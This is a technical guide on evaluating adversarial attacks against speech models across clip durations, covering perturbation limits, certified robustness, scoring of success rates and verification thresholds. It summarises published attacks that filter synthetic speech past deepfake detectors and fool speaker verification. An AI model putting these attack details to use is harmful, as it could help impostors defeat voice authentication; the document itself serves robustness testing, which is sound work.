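A sound placed before the speech keeps the same length, peak and total energy as the recording grows, but its share of the input shrinks. A test should vary the amount of speech after the sound and the gap between them, and include recordings longer than the model's window. A sound trained without gaps may depend on the speech starting immediately. Liu and colleagues included gaps when training the version they played through loudspeakers, with up to 2 seconds of random silence on each side of the sound.

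### Filtering the whole recording

A filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of nearby samples. The weights, called taps, are the same throughout the recording, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat or crop the perturbation to fit the recording's length.

In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) used filters to get synthetic speech past detectors. They trained a separate filter for each of the 13 synthesis methods in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, using half of the recordings for training and half for testing. They fixed each filter's central tap at 1, so the original sound passed through and the other taps changed it.

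| Detector | EER, no filter | Highest EER with a filter trained on that detector | Taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 13.87% | 513 |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.95% | 513 |
| Detector built on wav2vec 2.0 | 1.01% | 12.30% | 1,025 |

At 16,000 samples a second, a 513-tap filter spans 32 milliseconds. The 513-tap filters trained on AASIST did not always transfer to other detectors. They raised RawNet2's EER to 11.18% but lowered the wav2vec 2.0 detector's to 0.19%, so they made synthetic speech easier for that detector to identify.

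AASIST's EER fell to 6.62% with 4,097 taps, although Panariello and colleagues expected longer filters to give stronger attacks and more distortion. As with tiles, the longer form includes the shorter one, because setting all but 513 of a 4,097-tap filter's taps to zero gives a 513-tap filter. The fall therefore reflects how well the training worked or how well the result carried over to new recordings, not a limit of long filters.

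They describe the filters as optimised independently of the utterance and its duration. This is true of the design, but they did not test whether the filters work equally well at every duration, and they report results only by detector and filter length. A breakdown by clip duration might not have revealed much, because they do not mention changing AASIST's 4-second window, so short and long recordings may have reached the detector at the same length. And even a filter with exactly the same effect on every second of speech could succeed more often at some durations than at others, as a constant push did in the simple model of steadiness and dilution.

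*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack on speaker verification, which alters synthetic speech so that the model scores it as more similar to the target speaker. The attack passes the samples, and in its larger versions also their squares, cubes and higher powers, through separate filters, then adds the results and divides by the largest sample. Todisco and colleagues trained each filter for one speaker and one synthesis method. The filtered speech fooled all three of their verification models more often than unfiltered synthetic speech did, with the largest increase for the model used to train the filters.

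The distortion was so severe that an automatic estimate of speech quality, typically about 3 to 4 out of 5, fell to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered speech more easily than unfiltered speech for nearly every synthesis method. Todisco and colleagues, too, call their filter independent of duration and break down their results by filter size, verification model and synthesis method but not by duration.

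The powers make this attack sensitive to loudness. If the input is twice as loud, the output of the ordinary branch doubles, but the cubed branch grows 8 times and the fifth-power branch 32 times. A tester who normalises short and long clips differently would therefore apply a different attack to each. A plain filter like Malafide doesn't have this problem, because its output doubles when its input does.

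A tile continues through a pause at full strength, whereas a filter applied to digital silence produces silence, apart from a few milliseconds of echo at the edges. It therefore makes almost no difference whether the tester zero-pads a clip before or after filtering, but the order matters a lot for a tile. Tests of filters should instead vary the speech itself, including the voice and the recording channel, because the size of the change depends on which frequencies the speech contains.

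### Peak, ℓ2 norm and SNR

Researchers usually limit a perturbation by its peak, its ℓ2 norm or its SNR. The peak is the largest sample in absolute value. If a perturbation has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude a over n samples, its norm is

‖δ‖₂ = a · √n

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, point out that this norm grows with the length of the utterance, while the SNR already accounts for length. The table shows the effect of going from 3 to 30 seconds of equally loud speech without adjusting the attack.

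| Form | Peak | ℓ2 norm | SNR over the whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled perturbation | Same | 3.16 times as large | Same |
| One short segment | Same | Same | 10 dB higher |
| Plain filter | About the same | About 3.16 times as large | About the same |

The factor of 3.16 is the square root of 10. The short segment's SNR rises because the calculation spreads its energy over ten times as much audio, even though the segment is no quieter.

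A fixed ℓ2 limit is therefore much stricter on long recordings if the perturbation covers the whole recording. A limit of 1 allows a typical amplitude of 0.0046 at 3 seconds but only 0.0014 at 30 seconds, a drop of 10 dB. A fixed SNR limit over the whole clip is looser on long recordings if the perturbation covers only a short segment. At an SNR of 20 dB, a one-second perturbation can be 15.2 dB below the speech in a 3-second clip, but only 5.2 dB below it in a 30-second clip.

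The choice of limit can reverse a result. In the simple model, the strong attack succeeds 57% of the time at 3 seconds. The next table gives its success rate at 30 seconds if the attacker uses the largest perturbation each limit allows and the push on the embedding is proportional to the perturbation's amplitude.

| Held fixed from 3 s to 30 s | Whole clip covered | One 3-second segment |
|---|---|---|
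| Peak | 71% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2 norm | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| SNR over the whole clip | 71% | 4.5% |

When the perturbation covers the whole recording and the speaker model is the same, longer recordings are easier to attack at a fixed SNR and much harder to attack at a fixed ℓ2 norm. A paper may therefore report greater robustness on long recordings only because its attack was limited to a lower amplitude on them.

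Some papers report the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech, as Xie, Shi and colleagues did. For a tiled perturbation, this ratio is nearly independent of duration. But a longer recording is more likely to contain one very loud syllable, which lowers the ratio even though the perturbation is unchanged.

### What a certified radius means at different durations

A failed attack doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed, whereas a certified radius R guarantees that no added perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the model's answer for a given recording. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov et al., 2025) computes such radii for speaker identification.

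They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a recording and averages the resulting embeddings. The guarantee applies to this averaging system, not to the original model. The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the averaged embedding is clearly closer to the best-matching speaker than to the runner-up. In practice, the number of noisy copies is limited, so Korzh and colleagues calculate a lower bound on φ that holds with high confidence.

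Their standard test used 3-second clips, 1,118 enrolled speakers and noise with σ = 0.01. They also tried clips of 5 and 7 seconds, and plotted results for radii up to a few thousandths. Duration does not appear in the formula, so a radius of 0.004 is nominally the same guarantee at 3 seconds and at 30. But a fixed radius allows less noise per second as the clip gets longer. If the samples range from −1 to 1 and the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation of norm 0.004 spread evenly over the clip has an SNR of 68.8 dB at 3 seconds, 72.4 dB at 7 seconds and 78.8 dB at 30 seconds.

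All of these perturbations are extremely weak. Even at 3 seconds, the typical amplitude would be about 0.00002, less than one step of a 16-bit recording. A tile at the ±0.01 limit used in the length-agnostic test could have a norm of up to 2.2 on a 3-second clip, about 550 times this radius. The guarantee doesn't cover a perturbation that large, but this doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

Korzh and colleagues found that a larger share of longer clips was certified at a given radius, though the gains levelled off. They attribute this to the smaller relative distortion in longer audio. This holds for a perturbation with a fixed norm, but it doesn't explain why the computed radius grows. The smoothing noise has the same σ per sample at every duration, so its SNR doesn't change. The radius can increase only if φ does, and φ probably increases because longer speech gives a steadier embedding.

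The radius would have to be 1.53 times as large at 7 seconds as at 3 to give the same protection in decibels. If it grows by less, the longer clip has a larger certified radius but a weaker guarantee per second. Once the radius stops growing, every doubling of duration weakens the guarantee by another 3 dB.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, show how large this effect can be. They certified one classifier on one-second spoken commands and another on five-second environmental sounds. With σ = 0.0025, both datasets had a median certified radius of 0.007996, but the equivalent SNR was 83.98 dB for the commands and 90.97 dB for the environmental sounds. They attribute the gap to the waveforms' different energies. Since they had normalised both datasets to the same average power, the difference in energy comes from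 duration. A fivefold increase in duration predicts a gap of 10 · log₁₀(5) = 6.99 dB, which matches their result.

The median radii are identical in the two datasets because both are the largest the test can give. Park and colleagues tested 10,000 noisy copies of each clip and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ, or 0.007996 at σ = 0.0025, and a clip reaches it when the classifier gives the same answer for every copy. The equal radii therefore don't show that the two classifiers are equally robust, and a longer recording can't have a larger radius once it reaches this maximum. Raising σ raises the maximum, but the added noise can reduce accuracy. When σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, the share of environmental sounds that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 68.7% to 65.5%.

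A guarantee about peaks is even harder to keep constant across lengths. In a recording of n samples, a perturbation that reaches the peak limit at every sample has an ℓ2 norm of √n times that limit, so the peak that a fixed ℓ2 radius can guarantee shrinks as the recording gets longer. Korzh and colleagues write that certifying against peak-limited perturbations independently of audio length "seems unsolvable".

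They also ran actual attacks on 3- and 5-second clips at the same attack levels. If those levels are ℓ2 norms, as their notation suggests, the perturbations in the 5-second clips were 2.2 dB weaker relative to the speech. Any advantage for the longer clips would then come partly from how they set the levels.

### Silence, loudness and local SNR

The SNR of a whole clip depends on how much silence it contains. Suppose a tile is 20 dB below the speech in a 3-second clip. If the tester pads the clip with silence to 20 seconds and then tiles the perturbation over all of it, the average power of the speech falls by 8.2 dB while the perturbation's stays the same, so the SNR drops to 11.8 dB. If the tester adds the perturbation first and pads afterwards, both averages fall by 8.2 dB and the SNR stays at 20 dB, even though the perturbation over the words is equally strong in both cases.

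A local SNR avoids this by comparing the speech and the perturbation only where they overlap. For a tiled perturbation, the tester can calculate it over the parts of the recording that contain speech. For a segment added on top of the speech, it covers only the altered stretch. A sound played before the speech has no overlap, so the tester can instead compare the sound's power with the power of the speech that follows and report the sound's length separately.

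Liu and colleagues instead shaped their sounds to resemble everyday noises, such as a phone notification, and calculated the SNR of each sound against the original noise. This SNR doesn't depend on the duration of the utterance, but also doesn't depend on the loudness of the speech. It was also a poor guide to how natural the sounds seemed to listeners. The sounds for one Whisper model had an SNR of 25.1 dB and scored 2.4 out of 5 for naturalness, while those for another had an SNR of only 12.6 dB and scored 2.9. Ratings varied widely between listeners, so the difference in naturalness may be due to chance, but the much higher SNR didn't make the sounds seem more natural.

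The usual methods of loudness normalisation can also make a perturbation's strength depend on clip duration. For example, if a 30-second recording has a peak of 0.8 and a 3-second cut from it has a peak of 0.4, scaling both to a peak of 0.8 doubles the amplitude of the speech in the short clip, so the same tile is 6 dB weaker relative to it. Scaling to the same average power causes a similar problem when clips contain different proportions of silence. If a 3-second clip is zero-padded to 20 seconds before scaling, its speech would end up 8.2 dB louder than it would without the padding.

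It is safer to calculate the gain once, from the speech in the clean recording, and use it for every cut of that recording, with and without the attack. Park and colleagues also recommend calculating the gain once from the clean audio, and ask researchers to report how they set it.

Changing the gain after adding the perturbation also makes the measured SNR misleading. If a recording's amplitude is doubled and nothing else changes, its apparent SNR is 0 dB, because subtracting the original leaves a second copy of the speech. Malacopula rescales its output, so a tester would have to match the output's volume to the original's before measuring the perturbation.

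Park and colleagues found that clipping noisy waveforms to between −1 and 1 made the total change 231 to 272 times as large as the noise they had added, and peak normalisation made it about 351 times as large. Their figures imply that the waveforms had a typical amplitude of about 1, so clipping at ±1 cut off much of the sound. Their published formula for peak normalisation restores the original peak and should have changed very little, so their code probably scaled the peak to a fixed value instead. In both cases, the ratios mostly measure how much the processing changed the clean audio. Comparing the processed clean clip with the processed noisy clip would isolate the effect of the noise.

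### What to hold fixed

The right limit depends on the question.

| Question | Hold fixed | Allow to change |
|---|---|---|
| Does one tiled perturbation keep working on longer recordings? | The tile and the gain of the speech | ℓ2 norm, number of copies |
| Which of two attacks that cover the whole recording is stronger at each duration? | SNR over the speech | Peak, ℓ2 norm |
| How much can one short sound do as the recording grows? | Its length and its loudness relative to the speech | SNR over the whole clip, share covered |
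| Does a filter keep working on longer recordings? | The taps and the gain of the speech | ℓ2 norm |
| Does a certificate protect long recordings as well as short ones? | SNR over the whole clip | The ℓ2 radius needed |

To compare certified guarantees across durations, the tester converts each recording's certified radius R to an SNR with 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / R), where ‖x‖₂ is the norm of the clean recording. The tester then counts how many recordings at each duration have an SNR at or below the same threshold. A lower SNR means a stronger guarantee, since it covers perturbations that are louder relative to the recording.

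Attacks retrained for each duration need a separate comparison, because a tile trained on 3-second clips and one trained on 30-second clips can differ in quality even at the same SNR, as the 200- and 600-millisecond tiles probably did. Testing both tiles at both durations, at the same SNR over the speech, would separate the effect of the training clips' length from the effect of the recording's length.

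## Scoring success at each duration

The success rate depends on what counts as a success, even if a tester cuts the same recordings to 3 and 30 seconds and perturbs both equally strongly. Speech models make mistakes without any attack, often more on short clips. A score that mixes those mistakes with the attack's effect can create a false trend with duration or hide a real one.

### Four scores for one attack

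Suppose a tester runs a speaker-identification system on 100 clips of the same duration, before and after an attack, and sorts the clips into five groups.

| Group | Answer before | Answer after | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | 44 |
| B | Right | Wrong | 36 |
| C | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| D | Wrong | The same wrong speaker | 10 |
| E | Wrong | A different wrong speaker | 6 |

With N for the total number of clips, these counts give four different scores for the same attack.

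| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers under attack | (B + D + E) / N | 52% |
| Changed answers | (B + C + E) / N | 46% |
| Excess over the clean error rate | (B − C) / N | 32 points |
| Conditional success rate | B / (A + B) | 45% |

Papers name these scores inconsistently. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* counts any answer that differs from the true one as an untargeted success, which is the first score. Karimov and colleagues use "fooling rate" for both the first and the second. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling radar-image classifiers, uses the same name for the fourth. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also uses the fourth, for audio attacks on models that take sound, video and text, but calls it the attack success rate.

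*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restricts the success rate to correctly classified inputs in order to separate the attack's effect from errors the model makes anyway. It attacks only those inputs, so group C is empty and

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − conditional success rate)

Mixing two definitions of success rate can distort a comparison between attacks. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) compares several attacks on a city-sound classifier with a clean accuracy of 86.22%. PGD seems to leave an accuracy of 43.06%, and its listed success rate of 50.06% matches the conditional formula, 1 − 43.06/86.22. For CGAN, the corresponding figures are 20.17% and 79.83%. These add up to 100%, so this success rate seems to count all wrong answers. The conditional formula would give 76.6% for CGAN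 and cut its lead over PGD from 29.8 to 26.5 points.

If the attack corrects none of the model's mistakes, the share of wrong answers exceeds the conditional success rate s by e(1 − s), where e is the clean error rate. The choice between the two scores therefore matters most for weak attacks on error-prone models. The same paper's speaker model had a clean accuracy of 99.66% on LibriSpeech, so its two scores could differ by at most 0.34 percentage points. The synthetic-speech detectors of Deng and colleagues were also accurate enough that the choice should rarely matter much.

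Calculating the conditional success rate requires the answer for each clip, not just the two error rates. In the example, the attack raises the error rate from 20% to 52%. Dividing the increase by the clean accuracy gives 32/80, or 40%, but the conditional rate is 45% because the attack also corrected the answers for four clips.

Targeted attacks usually need less correction for the model's errors on clean clips. *DUAP* tests whether recordings of 80 people pass as one target speaker, with 81 speakers enrolled. If a model misidentified 19% of clean clips and its errors were spread evenly over the 80 wrong speakers, it would assign only 0.24% of the clips to the target. Real errors tend to fall on similar voices, though, so a tester should still count the clean clips that the model assigns to the target.

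### Speaker models make more errors on short clips

The clean error rate usually rises as clips get shorter, but how steeply it rises depends on the model's training and the recordings. Jung and colleagues tested an ECAPA-TDNN model before and after fine-tuning it on 6-second clips. The table shows its equal error rate (EER) on VoxCeleb1-O, on the harder VoxCeleb1-H trial list, and on VOiCES, which contains distant speech in noisy, echoing rooms.

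| Test set | Model | Full-length recordings | 5 s enrolment, 1 s test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | Original | 1.08% | 4.84% |
| VoxCeleb1-O | Fine-tuned | 0.94% | 5.67% |
| VoxCeleb1-H | Original | 2.00% | 6.95% |
| VoxCeleb1-H | Fine-tuned | 1.91% | 8.10% |
| VOiCES | Original | 4.84% | 18.53% |
| VOiCES | Fine-tuned | 3.93% | 22.67% |

Fine-tuning improved every result on full-length recordings and worsened every result on short ones. If a tester counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, the same attack could seem more sensitive to duration on the fine-tuned model just because that model makes more errors on short clean recordings.

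Both the enrolment and the test speech are shorter in the last column, so the shorter test clip may not account for the whole increase. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022), which describes a US standards agency's evaluation on telephone speech, reports better results with three enrolment recordings than with one. A test of duration should therefore keep the enrolment recordings the same.

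The clean error rate can also keep changing at durations well beyond a few seconds. For a top system in that challenge, performance on one collection of calls dropped sharply when test speech went from 20 to 10 seconds. On another collection, it had already dropped from 30 to 20 seconds.

### The score can reverse the trend

The simple model of steadiness and dilution shows how much the choice of score can matter. The table covers the model's weak attack (b = 0.8) and strong attack (b = 1.2), both applied to the whole clip.

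| Score | 3 s | 10 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error rate | 19.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Weak attack, wrong answers | 43.1% | 37.6% | 29.2% |
| Weak attack, excess | 23.8 points | 31.9 points | 28.9 points |
| Weak attack, conditional | 29.5% | 33.8% | 29.0% |
| Strong attack, wrong answers | 56.9% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Strong attack, conditional | 46.5% | 60.1% | 70.7% |

Between 3 and 30 seconds, the weak attack's success falls on the first score, rises on the excess and barely changes on the conditional rate. The conditional rates at 3 and 30 seconds are nearly equal partly by chance, since the rate is higher at 10 seconds and would fall to about 16% at 100 seconds. The strong attack's success rises by 24 points on the conditional rate but only 14 when wrong answers are counted, so counting wrong answers understates the increase.

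Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone who perturbs a voice message for privacy wants the software to fail and doesn't care whether it would have failed anyway, so the right score is the share of wrong answers. A researcher who wants to know how duration changes the attack's effect must correct for errors the software also makes on the unperturbed audio.

The excess is a flawed correction because its maximum changes with duration. A perfect attack would have an excess of 80.7 points at 3 seconds and 99.7 points at 30 seconds, so it would appear to improve on longer clips even though its conditional success rate would be 100% at both durations.

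But the conditional rate compares different sets of clips at each duration. At 3 seconds it leaves out the 19.3% that the model gets wrong without an attack, and at 30 seconds only 0.3%. A tester can check whether this matters by also calculating the rate on recordings that the model gets right at every duration. These recordings are probably easier than average for the model, so the result doesn't represent the whole test set.

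The conditional rate is also misleading when answers vary at random. Suppose the perturbation does nothing, and the tester uses one random 3-second crop for the clean run and an unrelated one for the attacked run. If the errors on the two crops are independent, 19.3% of the clips that were right in the clean run will be wrong in the attacked run, so the conditional success rate will be 19.3%. At 30 seconds it will be 0.3%. The excess doesn't have this problem, because about as many clips change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Using the same crop in both runs also fixes the problem for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

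Models that generate free-form answers may give different answers to identical audio. Hussain and colleagues used a language model to judge such answers on one benchmark, and counted an attack as successful when the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. Running the clean audio twice would show how often the verdict changes this way without an attack.

### The decision threshold in verification

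In verification, an attack's success rate has no meaning without the acceptance threshold, θ. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count an impostor's attack as successful when the score is at least θ. A tester could use one threshold for all clips or a separate one for each duration.

Suppose genuine speakers have an average similarity score of 0.70 with 30-second clips and 0.50 with 3-second clips, while impostors average 0.10 with both. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The false acceptance and false rejection rates are then equal at a threshold of 0.40 for 30-second clips and 0.30 for 3-second clips. The next table shows the effect of an attack that shifts every score by 0.15 in the attacker's favor.

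| | 30 s, θ = 0.40 | 3 s, θ = 0.40 | 3 s, θ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speakers rejected, no attack | 0.6% | 20.2% | 4.8% |
| Genuine speakers rejected, attack | 10.6% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Impostors accepted, no attack | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Impostors accepted, attack | 10.6% | 10.6% | 33.8% |

With a single threshold for all durations, the impostor's attack succeeds equally often on short and long clips. With a separate threshold for each duration, it succeeds about three times as often on the short clips. For an attack that makes the system reject a genuine speaker, duration has a larger effect with the single threshold. These numbers are invented, but both ways of setting the threshold are reasonable, and a paper that reports only "success at the EER threshold" leaves unclear which was used.

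If the system under attack uses one threshold for every call, the test should too. *An Empirical Study on Text-Independent Speaker Verification based on the GE2E Method* (2020) chose a threshold of 0.42 on development recordings and kept it for two test sets. Performance on one of them was 59% worse with only clips under 4 seconds. A separate threshold for short clips might have reduced the errors, but a real system could use one only if it adjusted its threshold for duration.

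Some systems do adjust for duration, though not always with an explicit threshold for each length. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) combines several measurements into a calibrated score:

s′ = σ(w · q + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The list q contains the similarity score, the logarithms of the enrolment and test durations, the magnitudes of the two embeddings, and the signal-to-noise ratios of the two recordings. Training on example trials sets the weights w and the constant b.

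A fixed threshold on s′ therefore corresponds to a similarity threshold that changes with test duration. If the similarity has weight w_s and the natural logarithm of the test duration has weight w_t, going from 3 to 30 seconds moves the similarity threshold by 2.30 · w_t / w_s, because ln(10) is about 2.30. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) also uses duration measures as inputs to its calibration step.

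A perturbation can change the test embedding's magnitude and the recording's measured SNR as well as the similarity, so it can also affect the decision through calibration. The tester should therefore run the whole system, including calibration, instead of comparing raw similarities with a threshold. A system may also decline to decide, an option that *AMECxSV* (2026) discusses but does not adopt. If the system declines more often on short clips, leaving out the declined clips would change the success rate, so the tester should count them separately.

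The threshold should come from clean recordings and stay fixed during the attack. Some researchers report the EER under attack, as Panariello and colleagues did for synthetic-speech detectors. This means recalculating the threshold to suit the attacked clips, which a deployed system can't normally do. In the 30-second example, lowering the genuine scores by 0.15 makes the original system, with its threshold of 0.40, reject 10.6% of genuine speakers. The EER under attack is only 3.0%, because the threshold drops to 0.325.

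### Word error rate on short and long transcripts

For speech recognition, the tester first has to decide how to average over utterances. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) defines the standard word error rate (WER) by pooling the errors and words of all utterances, so long utterances count for more. The tester can instead calculate a WER for each utterance and average the results. If a 5-word utterance has 4 errors and a 45-word utterance has 5, the pooled WER is 9/50, or 18%, but the average WER is 46%.

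In the strongest setting of the live-speech attack by Xie and colleagues, the pooled WER was 35.6% and the average WER per utterance was 49.6%. The 3-second perturbation covers a larger share of a short utterance. The median WER was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

Clean WER can vary with length too. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), wav2vec 2.0 was tested on three collections of emotional speech. Between utterances of up to 10 words and the longest group, of about 30 words or more, WER fell from 46.4% to 25.0% in one collection, from 40.6% to 32.6% in another and from 73.3% to 38.8% in the third. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the idea that longer utterances offer more context.

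Some of the link between length and WER comes from how WER is calculated. In a three-word utterance, each error adds about 33 percentage points. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) found a median WER of exactly 100% for every length from one to seven words, and 84% for ten words or more. It attributes part of this pattern to the metric rather than to an effect of length on recognition.

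The conditional success rate is poorly suited to transcripts. If a recogniser gets each word wrong 2% of the time, independently, it transcribes 82% of 10-word utterances perfectly but only 45% of 40-word ones. Keeping only the perfectly transcribed utterances would discard more than half of the 40-word ones and favour the clearest recordings.

Researchers can instead use the rise in WER over the clean transcript, which corresponds to the excess. A control with random noise then shows whether any sound of the same strength would do similar damage. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, white noise at the same SNR left the WER within 0.2 points of its clean value, so ordinary noise doesn't explain their results. Ziv and colleagues also used a control, adding one random signal to all 1,000 recordings in each test.

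### Success by word count in the June 2026 study

Xie and colleagues also reported how often their attack passed its success threshold, a 10-point rise in WER, by word count. In this comparison, the perturbation started 2 seconds into the recording. The table shows results for attacks trained on LibriSpeech. Common Voice consists of short recordings that volunteers made on their own microphones.

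| Test set | Clean WER | 1–5 words | 6–15 words | 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2% | No clips | 91.2% of 194 | 74.9% of 1,337 |
| Common Voice | 26% | 95.3% of 383 | 97.9% of 10,189 | 95.7% of 254 |

The 16-point difference on LibriSpeech is too large to be due to chance if the utterances are independent, since the 95% margins of error are about 4 and 2 points. The difference on LibriSpeech was even larger for an attack trained on Common Voice, with 89.7% success on the medium utterances and 63.1% on the long ones.

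Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to recovery from context. They argue that the recogniser was already so inaccurate on Common Voice that it could not recover even on long utterances.

The small differences on Common Voice could also be a ceiling effect. The median rise in WER there was 182 points, far above the 10 needed for a success, so the attack could have damaged long utterances much less than short ones and still counted as a success. A stricter threshold would leave more room for a difference. WER rose by at least 100 points for 82.5% of the Common Voice utterances, but Xie and colleagues don't break this figure down by word count.

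They point out another problem with their results for different starting times. A later start needs a longer recording, so fewer clips qualify.

| Perturbation starts at | LibriSpeech clips | Success rate | Common Voice clips | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,850 | 76.5% | 13,606 | 98.3% |
| 2 s | 1,531 | 77.0% | 10,826 | 97.8% |
| 3 s | 1,263 | 64.3% | 7,530 | 96.2% |
| 4 s | 1,051 | 60.6% | 4,697 | 94.0% |

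Going from a 1-second to a 2-second start removed 262 of the 456 LibriSpeech utterances with 6 to 15 words, but only 55 of the 1,392 longer ones.

Losing medium-length utterances probably explains only a little of the fall from 77.0% to 60.6%. Removing all 194 and changing nothing else would lower the success rate to 74.9%, the rate for the long group. The remaining 14 points could come from the later start, from longer utterances within the long group, or from differences between the attacks, since the researchers trained a separate attack for each starting time. Testing every starting time on the same 1,051 clips would remove the effect of the filter.

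### A 10-point threshold depends on length

Xie and colleagues chose the threshold partly because a few added words can greatly raise the WER of a short utterance. Counting successes limits the effect of these extreme values, but longer utterances still need more errors to meet the threshold. A 10-word utterance needs one error, while a 35-word utterance needs four.

To see how much this could matter, suppose eight words fall within the 3 perturbed seconds. The attack ruins each of them independently with 30% probability and leaves all other words unchanged. The damage is then the same regardless of utterance length, and long utterances get no extra help from context.

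| Words in the utterance | Extra errors needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 94% |
| 20 | 2 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 45% |
| 35 | 4 | 19% |

The threshold alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the one on LibriSpeech. Recovery from context may also have contributed, but the success rates by word count don't show whether it did.

The threshold also matters if the perturbation covers the whole recording, but success can then rise or fall with length. If each word has a 5% chance of being ruined, the attack passes the 10-point threshold in 40% of 10-word utterances and 14% of 40-word ones. If the chance is 15%, the rates are 80% and 87%. As in the simple speaker model, chance has less effect in longer utterances, so success falls with length if the average damage is well below the threshold and rises if it is well above.

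Thresholds on characters have the same weakness, and small differences in how success is defined can matter for short commands. Neekhara and colleagues require a character error rate above 0.5, while *DUAP* requires at least 0.5. An attack that changes two of the four letters in "stop" has a rate of exactly 0.5, so it succeeds only under *DUAP*'s definition.

### Counting errors inside the perturbed window

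Measuring WER only within the perturbed seconds removes most of the dependence on utterance length, because the number of words in a 3-second window doesn't grow with the recording. If an utterance has n words, of which m are in the window, then

rise in WER = (m/n) × rise inside the window + (1 − m/n) × rise outside it

If the attack adds four errors to the eight words in the window and none elsewhere, the WER inside the window rises by 50 points regardless of the utterance's length. The WER of the whole utterance rises by 40 points if it has 10 words and by 10 points if it has 40.

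The two measures can show different trends in real data. When Xie and colleagues tested attacks built on wav2vec 2.0 against HuBERT with a one-second processing delay, the pooled WER was nearly the same after a 1-second clean opening (10.2%) and a 4-second one (10.6%). Yet the median WER inside the window was higher after the longer opening. The clips in that group were longer, which may have diluted the greater local damage in the pooled WER, although a median and a pooled rate are not directly comparable.

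To compute window WER, the tester has to match words to times in both the correct transcript and the recogniser's output, and set a rule for words that cross the edge of the window. Each window has only about eight words, so individual rates are coarse, and pooling errors over many utterances is safer than taking a median. The recogniser's transcript of the clean audio needs to be scored over the same window, since the recogniser may make mistakes there even without an attack.

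The window also excludes any errors the attack causes in later words, so the tester should report the increase in errors outside it as well. If the sound is played before the speech, the window contains no words and all the errors fall outside it. Counting errors by their distance from the end of the sound would then show whether the recogniser recovers as the speech continues.

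## Planning, running and reporting a test across durations

A tester first has to decide whether to reuse one perturbation at every duration or optimise a new one for each. Reusing one measures how general the attack is, while optimising new ones measures how robust the model is, because the attacker gets a new chance at each duration. This choice affects the rest of the plan, including how much computing the test needs and what a falling curve means.

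### Reusing a perturbation or optimising a new one

Suppose a reused perturbation succeeds on 75% of 3-second clips and 55% of 30-second clips. Either the model resists attacks better on long recordings, or this perturbation suits short ones. A second attack, optimised separately at each duration under the same strength limit, can help distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds on 80% and 78%, the model is almost as easy to fool at 30 seconds, and the reused perturbation doesn't transfer well to longer clips. If it succeeds on 80% and 58%, the model probably does resist attacks better on long recordings.

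That conclusion is only probable, because an attack can fail through poor optimisation as well as because the model is robust. Enough steps for a 3-second clip may be too few for a 30-second one, which has more samples to adjust. The tester can double the steps at the longest duration and see whether the success rate still rises. The tester can also start the optimisation from the reused perturbation and keep whichever version works better on each clip, so the optimised attack can't score below the reused one.

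The live-speech experiments by Xie and colleagues show why this matters. They compared a universal perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the same SNR limit and 3-second window for both. PGD optimised a new perturbation for each recording, with access to the whole recording and its transcript. It should have done at least as well, since the universal perturbation was one that PGD could have produced. But the universal perturbation caused a higher word error rate in 3 of the 12 timing settings, in one case 18.5% against 12.7%. Their own attack, which used only the speech before the window, reached 35.6% in a setting where PGD reached 17.0%.

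PGD's scores are better read as a measure of how far its optimisation got than as the ceiling for purely gradient-based attacks that Xie and colleagues describe, because much more damaging perturbations of the same strength clearly existed. Likewise, each point on a curve from any re-optimised attack is a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve, and the true maximum could be further above that minimum at some durations than at others.

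The curve for a reused perturbation may depend on the particular training run. Training several perturbations from different random starting points helps with this, but testing 10,000 clips instead of 500 doesn't, because all the clips receive the same perturbation.

### Choosing the durations and cutting the clips

The durations should match the system's intended use. A tester might choose 1, 2 and 4 seconds for voice commands, or 3, 10 and 30 seconds for a bank's phone line. Equal ratios between durations make more sense than equal steps, since three more seconds double the evidence about the voice in a 3-second clip but add little to a 27-second one. If the model has a fixed input window, the test also needs durations just below and just above it.

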